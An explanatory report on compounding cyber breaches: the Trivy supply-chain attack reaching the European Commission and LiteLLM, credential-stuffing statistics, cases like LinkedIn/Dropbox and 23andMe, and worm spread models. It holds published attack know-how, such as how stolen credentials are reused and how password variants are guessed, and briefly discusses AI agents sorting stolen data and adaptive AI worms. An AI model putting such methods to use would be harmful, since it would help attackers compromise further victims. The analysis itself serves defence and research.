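# Compounding cyber harm: how one AI-enabled breach can seed many later attacks

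## What is a compounding breach?

A compounding breach is a computer break-in that supplies the means for further break-ins. The intruder steals a password, a key or private records, which the intruder or a buyer then uses against a different victim.

One such chain reached the European Commission in March 2026. Criminals calling themselves TeamPCP had broken into Trivy, a free program that software teams use to check their code for security flaws, and released a version that stole login secrets from the machines it ran on. The Commission installed this version through its normal software updates. On 19 March the attackers obtained a key to one of the Commission's accounts at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing service, and used it to copy data from websites that the Commission hosts for up to 71 clients. Nine days later ShinyHunters, an extortion group, published the data on the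 dark web. It came to 340 gigabytes uncompressed and included names, email addresses and possibly some messages from members of the public. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for the EU's institutions, has high confidence that the attackers got in through Trivy, because the dates match, the attackers specifically targeted Amazon keys, and the Commission was running a compromised version at the time. CERT-EU also advised everyone whose data might have been published to watch for fraudulent messages that use it, so the breach may lead to more attacks.

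The seed breach is the break-in that starts a chain like this, here the one at Trivy. A follow-on breach, such as the Commission's, compromises another victim and depends on something taken in an earlier breach. A cascade is a seed breach and all the follow-on breaches that descend from it.

In this definition, "depended on" means that without the earlier theft, the attacker could not have got in by the route they used. "Another victim" excludes an intruder's movement within a single organisation. The Commission's stolen key could have opened more of its Amazon accounts. CERT-EU found no sign that the thieves used it that way, but if they had, the breach would have been larger without adding a victim to the chain. The 71 hosting clients' data was in the account the thieves had already entered, so the clients count as parties affected by a single follow-on breach. A client would become a follow-on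 victim only if somebody used the leaked files to attack it.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), a yearly study of cases from almost a hundred contributors, defines a breach as an incident that ended in the confirmed disclosure of data to an unauthorised party. Possible exposure does not count. A stolen key is data, so the theft from Trivy was a breach even before anyone used what was stolen.

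### How intruders get in

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets someone do what the software should forbid. An exploit is the code or procedure that takes advantage of the flaw, and a patch is the maker's fix. Patches protect only those who install them, and installing them takes time. Verizon found that in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists as already being exploited, and that the median time to a full fix was 43 days.

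An intruder who has a credential doesn't need a software flaw to get in. A credential is anything that proves identity to a computer system, such as a password, key, token or certificate. A token is a string issued to a program or logged-in user that grants access without a password. A website gives your browser one after you sign in so that you don't have to retype your password at every click, and anyone who copies it can use the site as you. Europol's *Steal, deal and repeat* (2025), the EU police agency's assessment of internet crime, warns that such tokens often stay valid for a long time even when nobody is using them.

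The remedy is to revoke stolen credentials, which means cancelling them so that the stolen copies no longer work. This fails if even one is missed. Trivy's developers first lost credentials on 27 February 2026 and revoked the ones they knew about on 1 March. Another token stayed valid and, according to CloudSEK's *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* (2026), reappeared in the attack of 19 March. CloudSEK sells threat monitoring, but the dates come from a chronology by Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy.

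Which route is more common depends on the stage of the attack. Verizon's analysts found that attackers first got in through a vulnerability in 31% of breaches and through credential abuse in 13%, whereas credential abuse used to be the more common of the two. Descope, a company that sells login software, points out that a change in methodology accounts for most of the fall in credential abuse, which still appears somewhere in 39% of the same breaches. The 39% figure is more useful for studying cascades, but it doesn't measure them, because it includes intruders who used a victim's own passwords to move around inside that victim's network.

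Most stolen credentials pass through a market before they are used again. Many come from infostealers, malware that copies saved passwords, tokens and files from an infected computer. Microsoft identified more than 394,000 Windows computers infected with one infostealer, Lumma, which police and Microsoft disrupted in 2025. Criminals called initial access brokers sell entry to hacked networks, often to ransomware gangs, which lock or steal a victim's files and demand payment. Brokers and their customers may sell the same access several times, and Europol's analysts note that several groups can then attack the same victim. The trade also makes it harder to trace how one breach led to another. Outsiders don't know whether TeamPCP passed its access to the Commission's account to ShinyHunters, or whether ShinyHunters only handled the extortion, according to Help Net Security's *Trivy supply chain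 attack enabled European Commission cloud breach* (2026).

An AI agent is a language model that runs tools and takes many steps towards a goal with little human direction. Agents matter to cascades because much of the work between one breach and the next is clerical. Someone has to search the stolen files, pick out the credentials, check which still work and decide which victims are worth pursuing. Europol's analysts think it likely that some criminals already specialise in this and sell it as a service, which suggests that the sorting takes substantial effort. An agent that did it cheaply would let attackers use more of what they steal.

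### What each kind of loot opens

A stolen password opens the account it belongs to and any other account where its owner has reused it. Criminals exploit this reuse through credential stuffing, which means trying username and password pairs stolen from one service on many others. Descope, drawing on Verizon's findings, reports that users are four times as likely to use a password that has already leaked as a weak new one. The password to a mailbox gives the most access, because the mailbox holds private correspondence and receives the reset links for its owner's other accounts. Europol calls the result a "vicious cycle", in which criminals use access to steal data and then use that data to gain more access.

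Anyone holding a token or key can get into an account, usually without a second login step such as a code sent to a phone, because the system issued it to somebody who had already proved who they were or to a program that has no phone. In 2025 thieves took tokens belonging to Drift, a chat tool for sales teams, and used them to enter the Salesforce accounts of firms that had connected the two services. Companies keep their customer records in Salesforce. IBM's *Cyberthreats in 2026* (2026) gives the case as an example of entry through a trusted supplier. Intruders can also use one key to get others. On the day they got the Commission's Amazon key, the intruders ran a program that searches for more secrets, and they used the key to create a new one under an existing user's name. The new key would have kept working if the Commission had cancelled only the stolen one.

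Stolen source code is valuable to a thief largely because of the credentials programmers have left in it. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026), a warning issued that July, advised companies to keep credentials out of code and configuration files and to scan their repositories and logs for any already there. The automated systems that build and test code hold even more credentials, because they need keys to everything they touch. The poisoned Trivy ran inside these systems. CloudSEK examined a selected sample of 35 organisations exposed to the campaign and found secrets within reach in 31 of them, though it does not claim that thieves took all of those secrets.

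Publishing rights give an attacker more reach than anything else on this list. Whoever holds the credential a supplier uses to release its software can send a malicious update to every customer under a name they trust. Five days after the poisoned Trivy appeared, two unauthorised releases came out for LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to AI services. Recorded Future's *Your Supply Chain Breach Is Someone Else's Payday* puts LiteLLM's downloads at roughly 97 million a month, though it has far fewer users because automated systems download the same package repeatedly. LiteLLM's developers believe that Trivy exposed their release credentials. The link is well supported, but CloudSEK's analysts concede that it is not proven, because nobody has published the login record that would tie a particular stolen token to the upload. A supply-chain compromise reaches many victims by breaking into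 a supplier, software package or service they all use. Malicious code that uses each victim's publishing rights to infect the next package, without a person directing each step, is also a worm, and the FBI lists two of that type among TeamPCP's tools.

Personal and business records rarely give criminals direct access to a computer, but they make lies more believable. Criminals who know a target's age, interests and contacts can write a more convincing fraudulent message, and with enough personal details they can apply for loans in the target's name. In what police call business email compromise, a fraudster poses as an executive or colleague to get an employee to transfer money or reveal a password. If the employee reveals a password, the records have led back to a credential. Records also stay useful longer than keys, because a company can revoke a token in a minute but nobody can revoke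 a date of birth or the contents of last year's letters.

Paid AI access is the newest item. Someone who steals a login or key to a commercial model can run it at the victim's expense and under the victim's name, which provides free computing power for the next attack. IBM's researchers found more than 300,000 ChatGPT credentials for sale on the dark web in 2025. That figure counts listings, and nobody tested how many worked. Europol's analysts caution that data sellers often pad their stock with fakes and old leaks. Attackers probably also took keys to AI services from LiteLLM, which exists to handle them. *The LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), by the security vendor CybelAngel, describes 153 gigabytes of stolen credentials that surfaced that August and that CybelAngel links to more than 2,000 organisations. Theft of a key is more serious if it belongs to an agent that a company runs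 in-house, because the agent may have permission to read files and operate other systems. Kevin Townsend argues in SecurityWeek's *The Blast Radius Problem* that stealing such a key could give the thief control of the whole system, but the article gives no example of this happening.

### Two look-alikes

An incident with hundreds of victims isn't necessarily a cascade. In parallel exploitation, attackers use one flaw against many organisations that run the same software. They breach each victim directly, so any one of them would still have been breached if the others had patched in time. In a shared failure, many organisations suffer at once because a supplier they all depend on stops working or sends out something broken, and no attacker gains anything to use against another victim.

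The distinction between parallel exploitation and a cascade matters a good deal for forecasting, though it may make no difference to a victim adding up the losses. Parallel exploitation cannot reach more victims than there are unpatched installations, and each installed patch lowers that limit by one. A cascade can exceed that limit because its reach depends on what the attackers found at the last victim, and a stolen key keeps working after the software is patched, until someone revokes it. The victim count of a parallel campaign, however large, therefore does not show how many new breaches each breach tends to cause.

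Published statistics seldom make this distinction. Verizon found third-party involvement in 48% of breaches, up 60% from the year before, and IBM's count of major supply-chain and third-party breaches quadrupled in five years. Broad categories like "third party" include much besides cascades, so these figures show growing dependence on suppliers but not how much of the harm spread from one victim to the next.

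### MOVEit, CrowdStrike and Snowflake

MOVEit Transfer is a program from Progress Software that organisations use to send one another large files. From 27 May 2023, according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA, FBI warn organizations that CL0P ransomware group exploits MOVEit Transfer vulnerability*, a gang called CL0P used a previously unknown flaw in the program to plant malware on internet-facing servers. CISA (2023) announced with the FBI on 7 June that the gang then used the malware to steal data from the databases behind those servers. This was parallel exploitation, because CL0P did not need anything from one customer to attack the next. On CISA's account, it needed nothing from inside Progress Software either, only a flaw in the company's product. The thefts could still have become seed breaches. If somebody used a password from one of the stolen databases to enter another company, that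 entry would be a follow-on breach, and the theft from the MOVEit customer would be its seed. The victims of the original campaign do not belong to one cascade merely because the same gang stole from them.

The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 is easier to classify. CrowdStrike, which sells security software, sent out a defective update that crashed Windows computers at airlines, banks and hospitals. In its apology that day, *To Our Customers and Partners* (2024), the company wrote, "This was not a cyberattack." Nobody stole anything, so there was no seed breach, and the episode was a shared failure. CISA did warn that criminals might use the confusion for phishing, or fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or running malware. Even if such a fraud had succeeded, it would not have been a follow-on breach, because it would have relied on news of the outage rather than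 on anything stolen.

The outage still shows how far one update can reach. Doan and Day (2024), in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft Windows devices*, reported Microsoft's estimate that 8.5 million machines were affected. According to *CrowdStrike Outage*, a summary from CHDS, a US homeland-security school, CrowdStrike corrected the update within an hour and a half, although customers took much longer to repair their computers. The update was an honest mistake, but a thief with the right to publish it could presumably have reached as many machines in the same time.

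Snowflake, which rents out databases where companies store and analyse their data, is the hard case. In 2024 a criminal group stole data from its customers and tried to extort money from many of them. Snowflake's own systems were not breached, although the thefts looked like a supplier's failure. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Breaches Snowflake Customers, Victims Extorted* reports that Mandiant, the security firm that investigated, traced every case it handled to stolen customer credentials, most of which infostealers had collected in several separate campaigns. CyberScoop reported that the accounts lacked a second login step and that some of the credentials were several years old.

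The thefts from Snowflake customers meet the test of dependence, because without the earlier infections the group would have had no passwords to use. The group collected a credential or two from each of many infected computers and used them on the same platform, so the episode is better described as many short cascades than as one large cascade from a single breach. Some of the thefts may not qualify as compounding breaches, because if the infected computer belonged to the Snowflake customer itself rather than to a contractor, both steps struck the same organisation. The figure usually given for the episode, 165 organisations, is the number that had by then been told they might have been exposed, so it is an upper limit for that date rather than a count of thefts.

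### How many, and how fast

The danger of a chain that passes the test depends on how many new victims each breach produces and how quickly. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of follow-on breaches that each breach directly causes. The term comes from epidemiology.

The count is hard to establish. For the campaign that began with Trivy, *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) repeats Mandiant's early figure of more than 1,000 affected online environments. CybelAngel's dataset points to more than 2,000 organisations. CloudSEK has evidence from more than 2,500 but declines to call them victims, because a company that might have run the poisoned code may have lost nothing. Any estimate of R is therefore uncertain, and will be high if every exposed organisation counts as a breach and much lower if only the confirmed ones do.

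Speed varies even more. The first suspicious activity at Trivy, on 19 March, came about four days and seventeen hours before the first malicious release of LiteLLM. At the Commission, staff received the first alerts five days after the theft of the key and shut the intruders out the next day. Some of the Snowflake credentials had been available for years before anyone used them. The FBI expects TeamPCP's associates to keep using what the group stole long after the first intrusions.

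## What did credential-stuffing waves show about stolen passwords?

Credential stuffing is easier to measure than most follow-on attacks. Billions of stolen passwords have ended up on public websites and criminal forums, where researchers can count them and companies can check them against their own accounts.

A credential-stuffing attack begins with login records stolen from one website. A careful site stores a hash of each password, a scrambled version that can't be turned back into the original. Thieves get around this by hashing long lists of likely passwords and looking for matches. Salting, or adding a random string to each password before hashing it, slows them down because they must work on each user separately. The thieves then pair each password they recover with the email address stored next to it.

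A program then enters each stolen username and password at the login page of a different site and records the ones that work. This is easy because more than 90% of sites use email addresses as usernames, according to *The Tangled Web of Password Reuse* (Das, Bonneau and colleagues, 2014). Many sites block a visitor who keeps guessing at one account, but the program needs only one try per account.

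### How often a stolen password still works

Google researchers gathered 1.9 billion usernames and passwords that had leaked from other companies and checked which of them opened a Google account (Thomas, Li and colleagues, 2017, *Data Breaches, Phishing, or Malware?*). Of the 751 million Google users they found in the leaks, 6.9% were still using the exposed password. Many of the leaks dated from 2012 to 2014, and the team collected them in 2016 and 2017, so much of this reuse had lasted for years. The rate was probably higher just after each theft, because by the time of the test some users had changed their passwords and Google had reset others.

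About 7% of these users, or 51.8 million accounts, were vulnerable to a thief who tried the leaked password at Google.

A real stuffing attack succeeds less than 6.9% of the time, because most people on a stolen list have no account at the site under attack. The success rate is the share of people on the list who have an account there, multiplied by the share of those people whose leaked password also works there. The table applies this formula to a list of one million pairs, using Google's 6.9% for the second share in one column and 17% in the other. Among people who appeared in several of seven large leaks, 17% had used the same password at least twice. That figure may be more accurate for an ordinary website soon after a theft.

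| Share of the list with an account at the site | Accounts opened if 6.9% reuse the password | Accounts opened if 17% reuse the password |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 690 (success rate 0.07%) | 1,700 (0.17%) |
| 10% | 6,900 (0.69%) | 17,000 (1.7%) |
| 50% | 34,500 (3.45%) | 85,000 (8.5%) |

These numbers are upper limits because they assume that the site blocks none of the logins. Even the lowest can be profitable because stolen logins cost almost nothing. *LinkedIn confirms 2012 hack exposed 117M user passwords* (2016) reports that a seller asked about $2,200 for 117 million LinkedIn logins in May 2016. That is roughly 53,000 logins per dollar, enough to open about 37 accounts at a success rate of 0.07%. The attacker also has to recover the passwords and run the program, but both are automatic.

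How thieves get passwords matters more than how many they get. Google's team also studied phishing and keyloggers, malware that records what a victim types. About 25% of phished passwords and 12% of keylogged ones matched the victim's current Google password. A working password didn't always let the thief in, because Google also checks whether a login comes from a familiar place and device. The odds of losing an account were about 12 times a random user's for someone whose valid password had leaked, 39 times after keylogging and 463 times after phishing. Phishing pages often collect the victim's location and device details along with the password, which helps a thief pass for the owner.

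Phished and keylogged passwords stolen in the first half of the year studied matched about as often as those stolen in the second half. The team had expected older passwords to match less often, and the result suggests that many victims never learned of the theft.

Infostealers copy each saved password along with the site it opens, so a buyer can log in directly. Password reuse exposes additional sites. Google's keylogger figure is a rough, weakly supported guide to how many of these passwords would work, since it is based on 192 working passwords among 1,616 users.

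### Slightly changed passwords

Many people vary a password instead of repeating it exactly. Das and colleagues matched leaked records by email address and found 6,077 people whose passwords had leaked from at least two sites. For 43% the passwords were identical, and for another 19% one password contained the other, typically with a few characters added at the end. The team also surveyed 224 people at universities, of whom 51% said they would reuse an existing password for a new email account and 26% that they would modify one.

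The team then wrote a program that took one leaked password and guessed its owner's password on another site by making common small changes. It guessed 30% of the non-identical passwords within 100 tries, and about 10% in fewer than ten. Counting identical passwords, a thief with one of these people's passwords could have guessed the other about 60% of the time within 100 tries, or about half the time within ten. The ten-try figure is more realistic because few sites would allow 100 wrong guesses.

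This sample was tiny, while the 17% in Google's data comes from 22 million people, so 43% is probably too high for the general population. *The Next Domino To Fall*, a Virginia Tech study, covered 28.8 million users and 107 services. Just over half of the users had reused a password or changed it only slightly, according to Dark Reading's *More Than Half of Users Reuse Passwords*. The study's guessing program cracked 16 million password pairs within ten tries each, including 30% of the modified passwords. The researchers also found people still reusing leaked passwords years after the breach. Both guessing programs predate today's language models, so a model that guesses variants would improve on something attackers could already do with little effort.

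### LinkedIn, Dropbox and Formspring

In 2012, one chain of breaches reached three companies in a little over three months. On 3 and 4 March, according to Paganini (2020) in *Russian national Yevgeniy Aleksandrovich Nikulin sentenced to 88 months in prison*, a hacker infected a LinkedIn employee's laptop, used that employee's access to enter the company's network and stole about 117 million user records. The thefts from Dropbox, the file-storage service, ran from 14 May to 25 July and took 68 million records. Those from Formspring, a question-and-answer site, ran from 13 to 29 June and took 30 million, according to Security Affairs' *Yevgeniy Nikulin, Russian hacker behind Dropbox and LinkedIn hacks found guilty*.

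Nikulin's trial in 2020 revealed how the breaches were linked. Courthouse News reported that he used credentials from LinkedIn to get into a Dropbox employee's work account. He then reached the Dropbox account of a Formspring employee, who had stored a file of passwords there, and one of those passwords gave him access to Formspring's network. The prosecutor told the jury, "The data from one intrusion facilitated the next." Nikulin received an 88-month prison sentence. The court also found that he had broken into Automattic, the parent company of WordPress.com, but according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Hacker Sentenced to Over 7 Years in Prison*, there was no evidence that he stole customer credentials there.

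Accounts differ on how the Dropbox breach happened. Dropbox said on 31 July 2012 that someone had used passwords stolen from other websites to sign in to a small number of customers' accounts and one employee's account. According to Money, the employee had used the same password on LinkedIn. Security Affairs and the security vendor Bitdefender say Nikulin used the LinkedIn data to phish Dropbox staff. In both accounts, the Dropbox breach was a follow-on breach that depended on data stolen from LinkedIn, but it would be an example of credential stuffing only if the attacker got in with the employee's reused password.

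In May 2016, a seller offered passwords that had been stolen from LinkedIn in 2012. LinkedIn had believed that thieves took 6.5 million passwords, and it reset those in 2012. It moved to cancel the rest only after the seller appeared and it learned that the theft was larger. For four years, a thief could have used more than 100 million passwords that LinkedIn had not cancelled, except where users had changed them on their own. Bitdefender names Facebook founder Mark Zuckerberg among the people who had reused a LinkedIn password elsewhere.

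Dropbox's stolen records also surfaced in 2016, and the company reset the password of anyone who had not changed it since mid-2012. In *Resetting passwords to keep your files safe* (2016), Dropbox said it had no sign that anybody had used the records to get into an account. The same man had stolen a similar number of records from LinkedIn, and the way each company stored its passwords probably explains much of the difference in what followed. Thomas, Li and colleagues had a readable password for 86% of the LinkedIn records in their collection and for none of the Dropbox records, because Dropbox had salted its passwords and the leaked file did not include the salt. This made the Dropbox records much less useful to later attackers.

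### Collection #1

In January 2019 a file called Collection #1 appeared on a hacking forum. It held 773 million email addresses and 21 million different passwords. Paganini (2019), in *Collection #1 dump, 773 million emails, 21 million passwords*, counted nearly 2.7 billion rows, which contained 1.16 billion distinct pairs of address and password, or an average of about 55 addresses for each password. Somebody had merged data from many breaches into one list for credential stuffing.

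The press treated Collection #1, a compilation of stolen logins, as a record. KrebsOnSecurity (2019), the site of the journalist Brian Krebs, interviewed the apparent seller and found that the data was at least two to three years old and that bigger hoards existed. Four more collections followed within weeks. Troy Hunt, who runs Have I Been Pwned, a service that tells people whether their details have leaked, argued in *The Race to the Bottom of Credential Stuffing Lists* that supply so far exceeded demand that the lists' value was collapsing.

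Password lists sell at low prices because sellers can easily copy them, so a low price is not evidence that the passwords had stopped working. Low prices also let in attackers who could not have paid more. At a success rate of 0.07%, an attacker who tried all 1.16 billion pairs at one site would get into about 800,000 accounts, although the site would probably notice that many attempts.

Merged lists also make cascades harder to trace. If a thief breaks into an account with an email address and password from Collection #1, the password may have leaked from any of several sites, and neither the victim nor anyone else can tell which. A count that includes only traceable cascades will therefore miss many that began with a stolen password.

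### 23andMe

The 2023 breach at 23andMe, which sells DNA tests, had the largest gap between the number of accounts broken into and the number of people exposed. The most detailed report on it is *Joint investigation into a data breach at 23andMe* (2025), by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and the UK's Information Commissioner. Between 29 April and 20 September 2023, an attacker used passwords stolen from other websites to log in to 18,222 accounts, more than half of them (9,974) in the first 18 days.

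Many customers had switched on DNA Relatives, which let them see the profiles of people who shared some of their DNA. Each of their accounts showed either 1,500 or 5,000 profiles, depending on the customer's subscription. The attacker copied the profiles visible from the accounts it had opened, collecting data on almost seven million people, nearly half of the company's active customers. The profiles included names, birth years, locations and ethnic origins. Customers whose own accounts the attacker opened could lose more, and 8,217 of them had health reports exposed.

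That comes to about 383 people for every account broken into. This is not a reproduction number, because the relatives lost data without anyone breaking into their accounts. They are affected parties in a single follow-on breach, as the Commission's hosting clients were. The case also shows that the harm from a reused password depends on what data the account can access. Most of the seven million could have had strong, unique passwords and still lost their data.

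23andMe missed several chances to stop the attack. In July the attacker logged in to one account more than a million times in a day and crashed the site. On 10 August someone wrote to the company claiming to have stolen the data of more than ten million customers, and the security team dismissed the message as a hoax. The company recognised the attack only in October, after an offer to sell the data appeared on Reddit, and then took four days to log everyone out and require new passwords.

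About 78% of customers had relied on a password alone. The attacker did not get into any account that had a second login step or used a Google or Apple login. Passkeys, which replace the password with a cryptographic key, would also have left the attacker nothing to reuse.

Sources still differ on how many accounts the attackers accessed. 23andMe first reported 14,000, and Fortune (2026) repeats that figure in its coverage of a lawsuit that California brought in May 2026, nearly three years after the attack. By then 23andMe had filed for bankruptcy and renamed itself Chrome Holding Co.

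### What people do when warned

How long stolen passwords stay useful depends largely on how quickly their owners change them. Thomas, Pullman and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Protecting accounts from credential stuffing with password breach alerting*, using an add-on for Google's Chrome browser. Each time a user logged in to a website, the add-on checked the username and password against more than four billion stolen pairs, without revealing them to Google, and showed a warning if they matched.

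In four weeks, 667,716 users of a security add-on made 21 million logins. About 1.5% of those logins used a stolen username and password, which produced roughly one warning for every two users. The share was 0.3% on financial sites and 6.3% on entertainment sites such as video streaming, so people seem to protect the accounts they value. These figures probably understate the problem, because people who install a security tool are likely to be more careful than most, and because the add-on reported a stolen username and password once but a safe login every time.

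Users changed the password after 26% of the warnings, and 94% of the new passwords were at least as strong as the old ones. They told the add-on to ignore another 26% of the warnings, and had done neither for the remaining 48% or so by the end of the four weeks. So after almost three-quarters of the warnings, users kept a password they had just learned was in criminal hands, though some may have changed it later.

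The add-on could check a password only when its owner logged in, so it could not warn people about accounts they had stopped using. The researchers suspected that password reuse is more common among those accounts, which a thief with the right username and password can still open.

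## What did worm outbreaks show about speed and size?

A stolen password can go unused for years, but every machine a worm infects starts attacking others immediately. Worm outbreaks are therefore the best record of how fast a chain of break-ins can run when nobody directs it. They were also conspicuous enough for researchers to count the infected machines. But a company with fifty infected machines is still one victim, so a worm's growth rate is not the same as R.

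### The logistic model

The simplest worms pick internet addresses at random and attack whatever answers. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, described the spread of such a worm with one equation:

da/dt = K a (1 − a)

Here a is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, and t is time in hours. K is the number of machines that one infected machine takes over per hour at the start, when almost every target is still free. The left-hand side is the speed at which a grows. It is proportional to a because every infected machine attacks, and to 1 − a because an attack achieves something only if it lands on a machine the worm doesn't already have. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

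a = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T)))

T is the moment at which the worm holds half of its targets.

K depends on how fast the worm searches and how common its targets are. In an example from lecture slides by ICIR, the research centre where Paxson worked, a worm tries 250 addresses per unit of time and 2% of addresses run the vulnerable program, so K is 5. A worm that exploits a flaw in popular software therefore spreads faster and infects more machines.

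The table starts with one infected machine out of 360,000 and sets K at 1.8 per hour, values close to those of the Code Red worm of 2001.

| Hours since the start | Infected machines | Share of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | under 0.001% |
| 2 | 37 | 0.01% |
| 4 | 1,330 | 0.4% |
| 6 | 43,000 | 12% |
| 7 | 163,000 | 45% |
| 8 | 300,000 | 83% |
| 10 | 358,000 | 99% |

At first the number of infected machines doubles about every 23 minutes (0.693 divided by K). Hardly anyone would notice for the first four hours, but the worm then infects most of the vulnerable machines between the sixth hour and the eighth. After that it mostly hits machines it has already infected. The number of vulnerable machines has little effect on the timing. With K unchanged, ten times as many targets would delay the curve by only about 77 minutes.

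### Code Red

Microsoft published a patch for a flaw in its web server on 26 June 2001. A worm that used the flaw appeared on 12 July, but a bug made every copy attack the same list of addresses, so it spread slowly. A corrected version appeared on 19 July. *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and Brown, 2002) reports that it infected more than 359,000 addresses in under 14 hours, a count made by monitoring a large block of unused internet addresses, where any incoming traffic was suspect. At its peak the worm infected more than 2,000 machines a minute.

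The equation fits this outbreak well. The corrected worm began spreading at about 10:00 UTC, and a curve that starts then with one infected machine reaches the halfway point at about 17:00. Staniford and colleagues fitted the equation to attacks recorded at a different site and got a K of 1.8 and almost the same halfway time. Moore, Shannon and Brown's data gave a K of 1.6.

Code Red stopped spreading at midnight UTC because its author had programmed it to, though by then it was already running out of targets. On 1 August it started spreading again, as programmed, and infected about 275,000 addresses in a day. Staniford and colleagues found that K had dropped to 0.7 and inferred that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the machines by then. That estimate was too high, because Moore and colleagues, who checked 10,000 of the July victims each day, found that only about a third had the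 patch when the worm came back, despite heavy news coverage. The share then rose to 64%. A fitted K is evidently only a rough guide to how many people have patched.

Most of the identifiable victims were home users and small businesses. The number of active infections rose at around 8 a.m. local time and fell in the evening, so many of the infected machines were probably office computers whose users didn't know they were running a web server. IP addresses are a poor way to count victims over more than a day, because internet providers keep reassigning them. Two million addresses sent out the worm in the first half of August, but never more than 143,000 in any ten minutes. The usual cost estimate, $2.6 billion, comes from the consultancy Computer Economics and includes Code Red II, an unrelated worm that used the same flaw.

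### Slammer

Slammer, also called Sapphire, began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. Within ten minutes, the worm had infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines. The researchers recorded 74,856 infected addresses, which they regard as a minimum.

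Slammer spread quickly because it fitted into one small message, which an infected machine could send without waiting for a reply. Each infected machine sent about 4,000 of these messages a second on average, compared with about 11 a second for Code Red. About 75,000 of the 4.3 billion possible addresses belonged to vulnerable machines, so an infected machine trying 4,000 random addresses a second would find a vulnerable one about every 14 seconds. That gives a doubling time of about ten seconds, close to the measured one. The same team give Code Red's doubling time as 37 minutes, but the fitted values of the growth rate K imply 23 to 26 minutes. The longer figure probably comes from treating K as the number of doublings per hour. On either figure, Slammer infections doubled more than 150 times faster than Code Red infections.

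Slammer's spread slowed after about three minutes because its own traffic filled the networks it was using. Many network operators blocked it within the hour, which relieved the congestion but prevented almost no infections, because the worm had already found nearly every vulnerable machine. A patch had been available for about six months. Slammer carried no destructive code, but its traffic alone led to cancelled flights and cash-machine failures.

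### WannaCry and NotPetya

The two big worms of 2017 both used a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched that March. WannaCry struck in May, encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. It faded after Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered a web address that the worm looked up before spreading. Copies that could reach the address shut themselves down. Code Red also contained code that limited its spread, but WannaCry's shutdown depended on someone finding and registering the address.

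NotPetya followed in June. According to Bad.Technology's *NotPetya Wiper Disguised as Ransomware Causes $10 Billion in Global Damage*, it arrived in a tampered update to MeDoc, a widely used Ukrainian accounting program, and hit hundreds of companies, including the shipping line Maersk, the drug maker Merck and FedEx. It looked like ransomware but permanently destroyed data. The break-in at MeDoc's maker was the seed breach, and the customers who installed the update were follow-on victims.

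Inside each network, NotPetya used the Windows flaw and also collected administrators' credentials, which it tried on other machines. A fully patched computer could therefore be infected because an administrator had logged in to an unpatched one. This makes NotPetya an exception to the claim in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) that patching a worm's fixed set of flaws has so far been enough to interrupt it. NotPetya spread mainly within the networks it had entered, wrecking machines as it went, and died out when it had run through them, without anyone switching it off.

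The standard estimate of NotPetya's damage, more than $10 billion worldwide, comes from the journalist Andy Greenberg, who attributed it to a White House assessment. Much of the harm fell on firms that the worm never infected. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020, revised 2021), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, traced the disruption from the companies the worm hit to their customers. The effect on customers amplified the initial drop in profits fourfold, and customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more. Roland (2020), in *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers*, took the $15 billion figure from the study's first draft, so it may not match the revised paper. Adding the $15 billion to the $10 billion would be wrong because the two estimates measure different things.

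These customers lost money because a supplier couldn't deliver, as the airlines did in the CrowdStrike outage. Nobody broke into them, so they were not follow-on victims. A worst-case estimate based only on the number of breached machines, or even breached companies, can therefore miss most of the loss.

### Two forecasts

In a paper published the year before Slammer, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver simulated a worm that started with a list of 10,000 likely targets and avoided searching the same addresses twice. In the simulation, it infected nearly all of 300,000 machines in roughly 15 minutes. They also argued that a worm with a complete list of targets could infect almost every vulnerable server on the internet in under 30 seconds. A slow worm hidden in ordinary file-sharing traffic, they argued, could reach 10 million machines.

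Slammer's ten minutes came close to the 15-minute forecast, though it had fewer vulnerable machines to infect. It searched at random, without a list of targets, but made up for this by sending far more attacks than the simulated worm's 100 a second. Bradner (2003) concluded in a column that the three researchers had been too conservative, which seems unfair because their 30-second worm was much faster than Slammer. They later decided that 30 seconds was too slow. Granneman, in *The math behind Flash Worms*, quotes a 2004 follow-up in which a simulated worm reached 95% of a million machines in 510 milliseconds. No known outbreak has come close to that speed. The forecast of a slow, hidden worm may have held up best, since Shai-Hulud, which has spread through software packages since 2025, also travels along connections that people already use and trust.

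Weaver and Paxson's *A Worst-Case Worm* (2004) estimated that the most damaging plausible attack on the services that most Windows computers run would cost the United States $50 billion. Bekker's *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion* (2004) called the calculation crude and said it was meant to help society judge how seriously to take the threat and how much to invest against it.

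NotPetya cost about a fifth of the forecast amount, worldwide and in 2017 prices. The forecast could still be right, because it was for a worm aimed at the United States and built to reach as many Windows machines as possible, while NotPetya started from the users of one Ukrainian accounting program. NotPetya's downstream losses also suggest that any estimate based only on infected machines would be too low.

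### Why worms of this kind became rare

Between the run of outbreaks that ended in 2004 and WannaCry, only Conficker, in 2008, spread on a comparable scale. The logistic model explains part of this gap. A worm with one fixed exploit can infect only machines that have that flaw, and an outbreak prompts people to patch it. The share of Code Red's victims with the patch doubled within two weeks of the worm's return. In 2004, Windows also began to ship with its firewall on, which put most home computers out of reach of worms that scan for victims at random.

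Fast worms also expose themselves. Staniford and colleagues point out that anyone watching Code Red could collect the addresses of some 300,000 vulnerable servers, because each one was attacking other machines. A criminal with a good new software flaw can usually earn more by using it quietly on chosen victims, as CL0P did with MOVEit.

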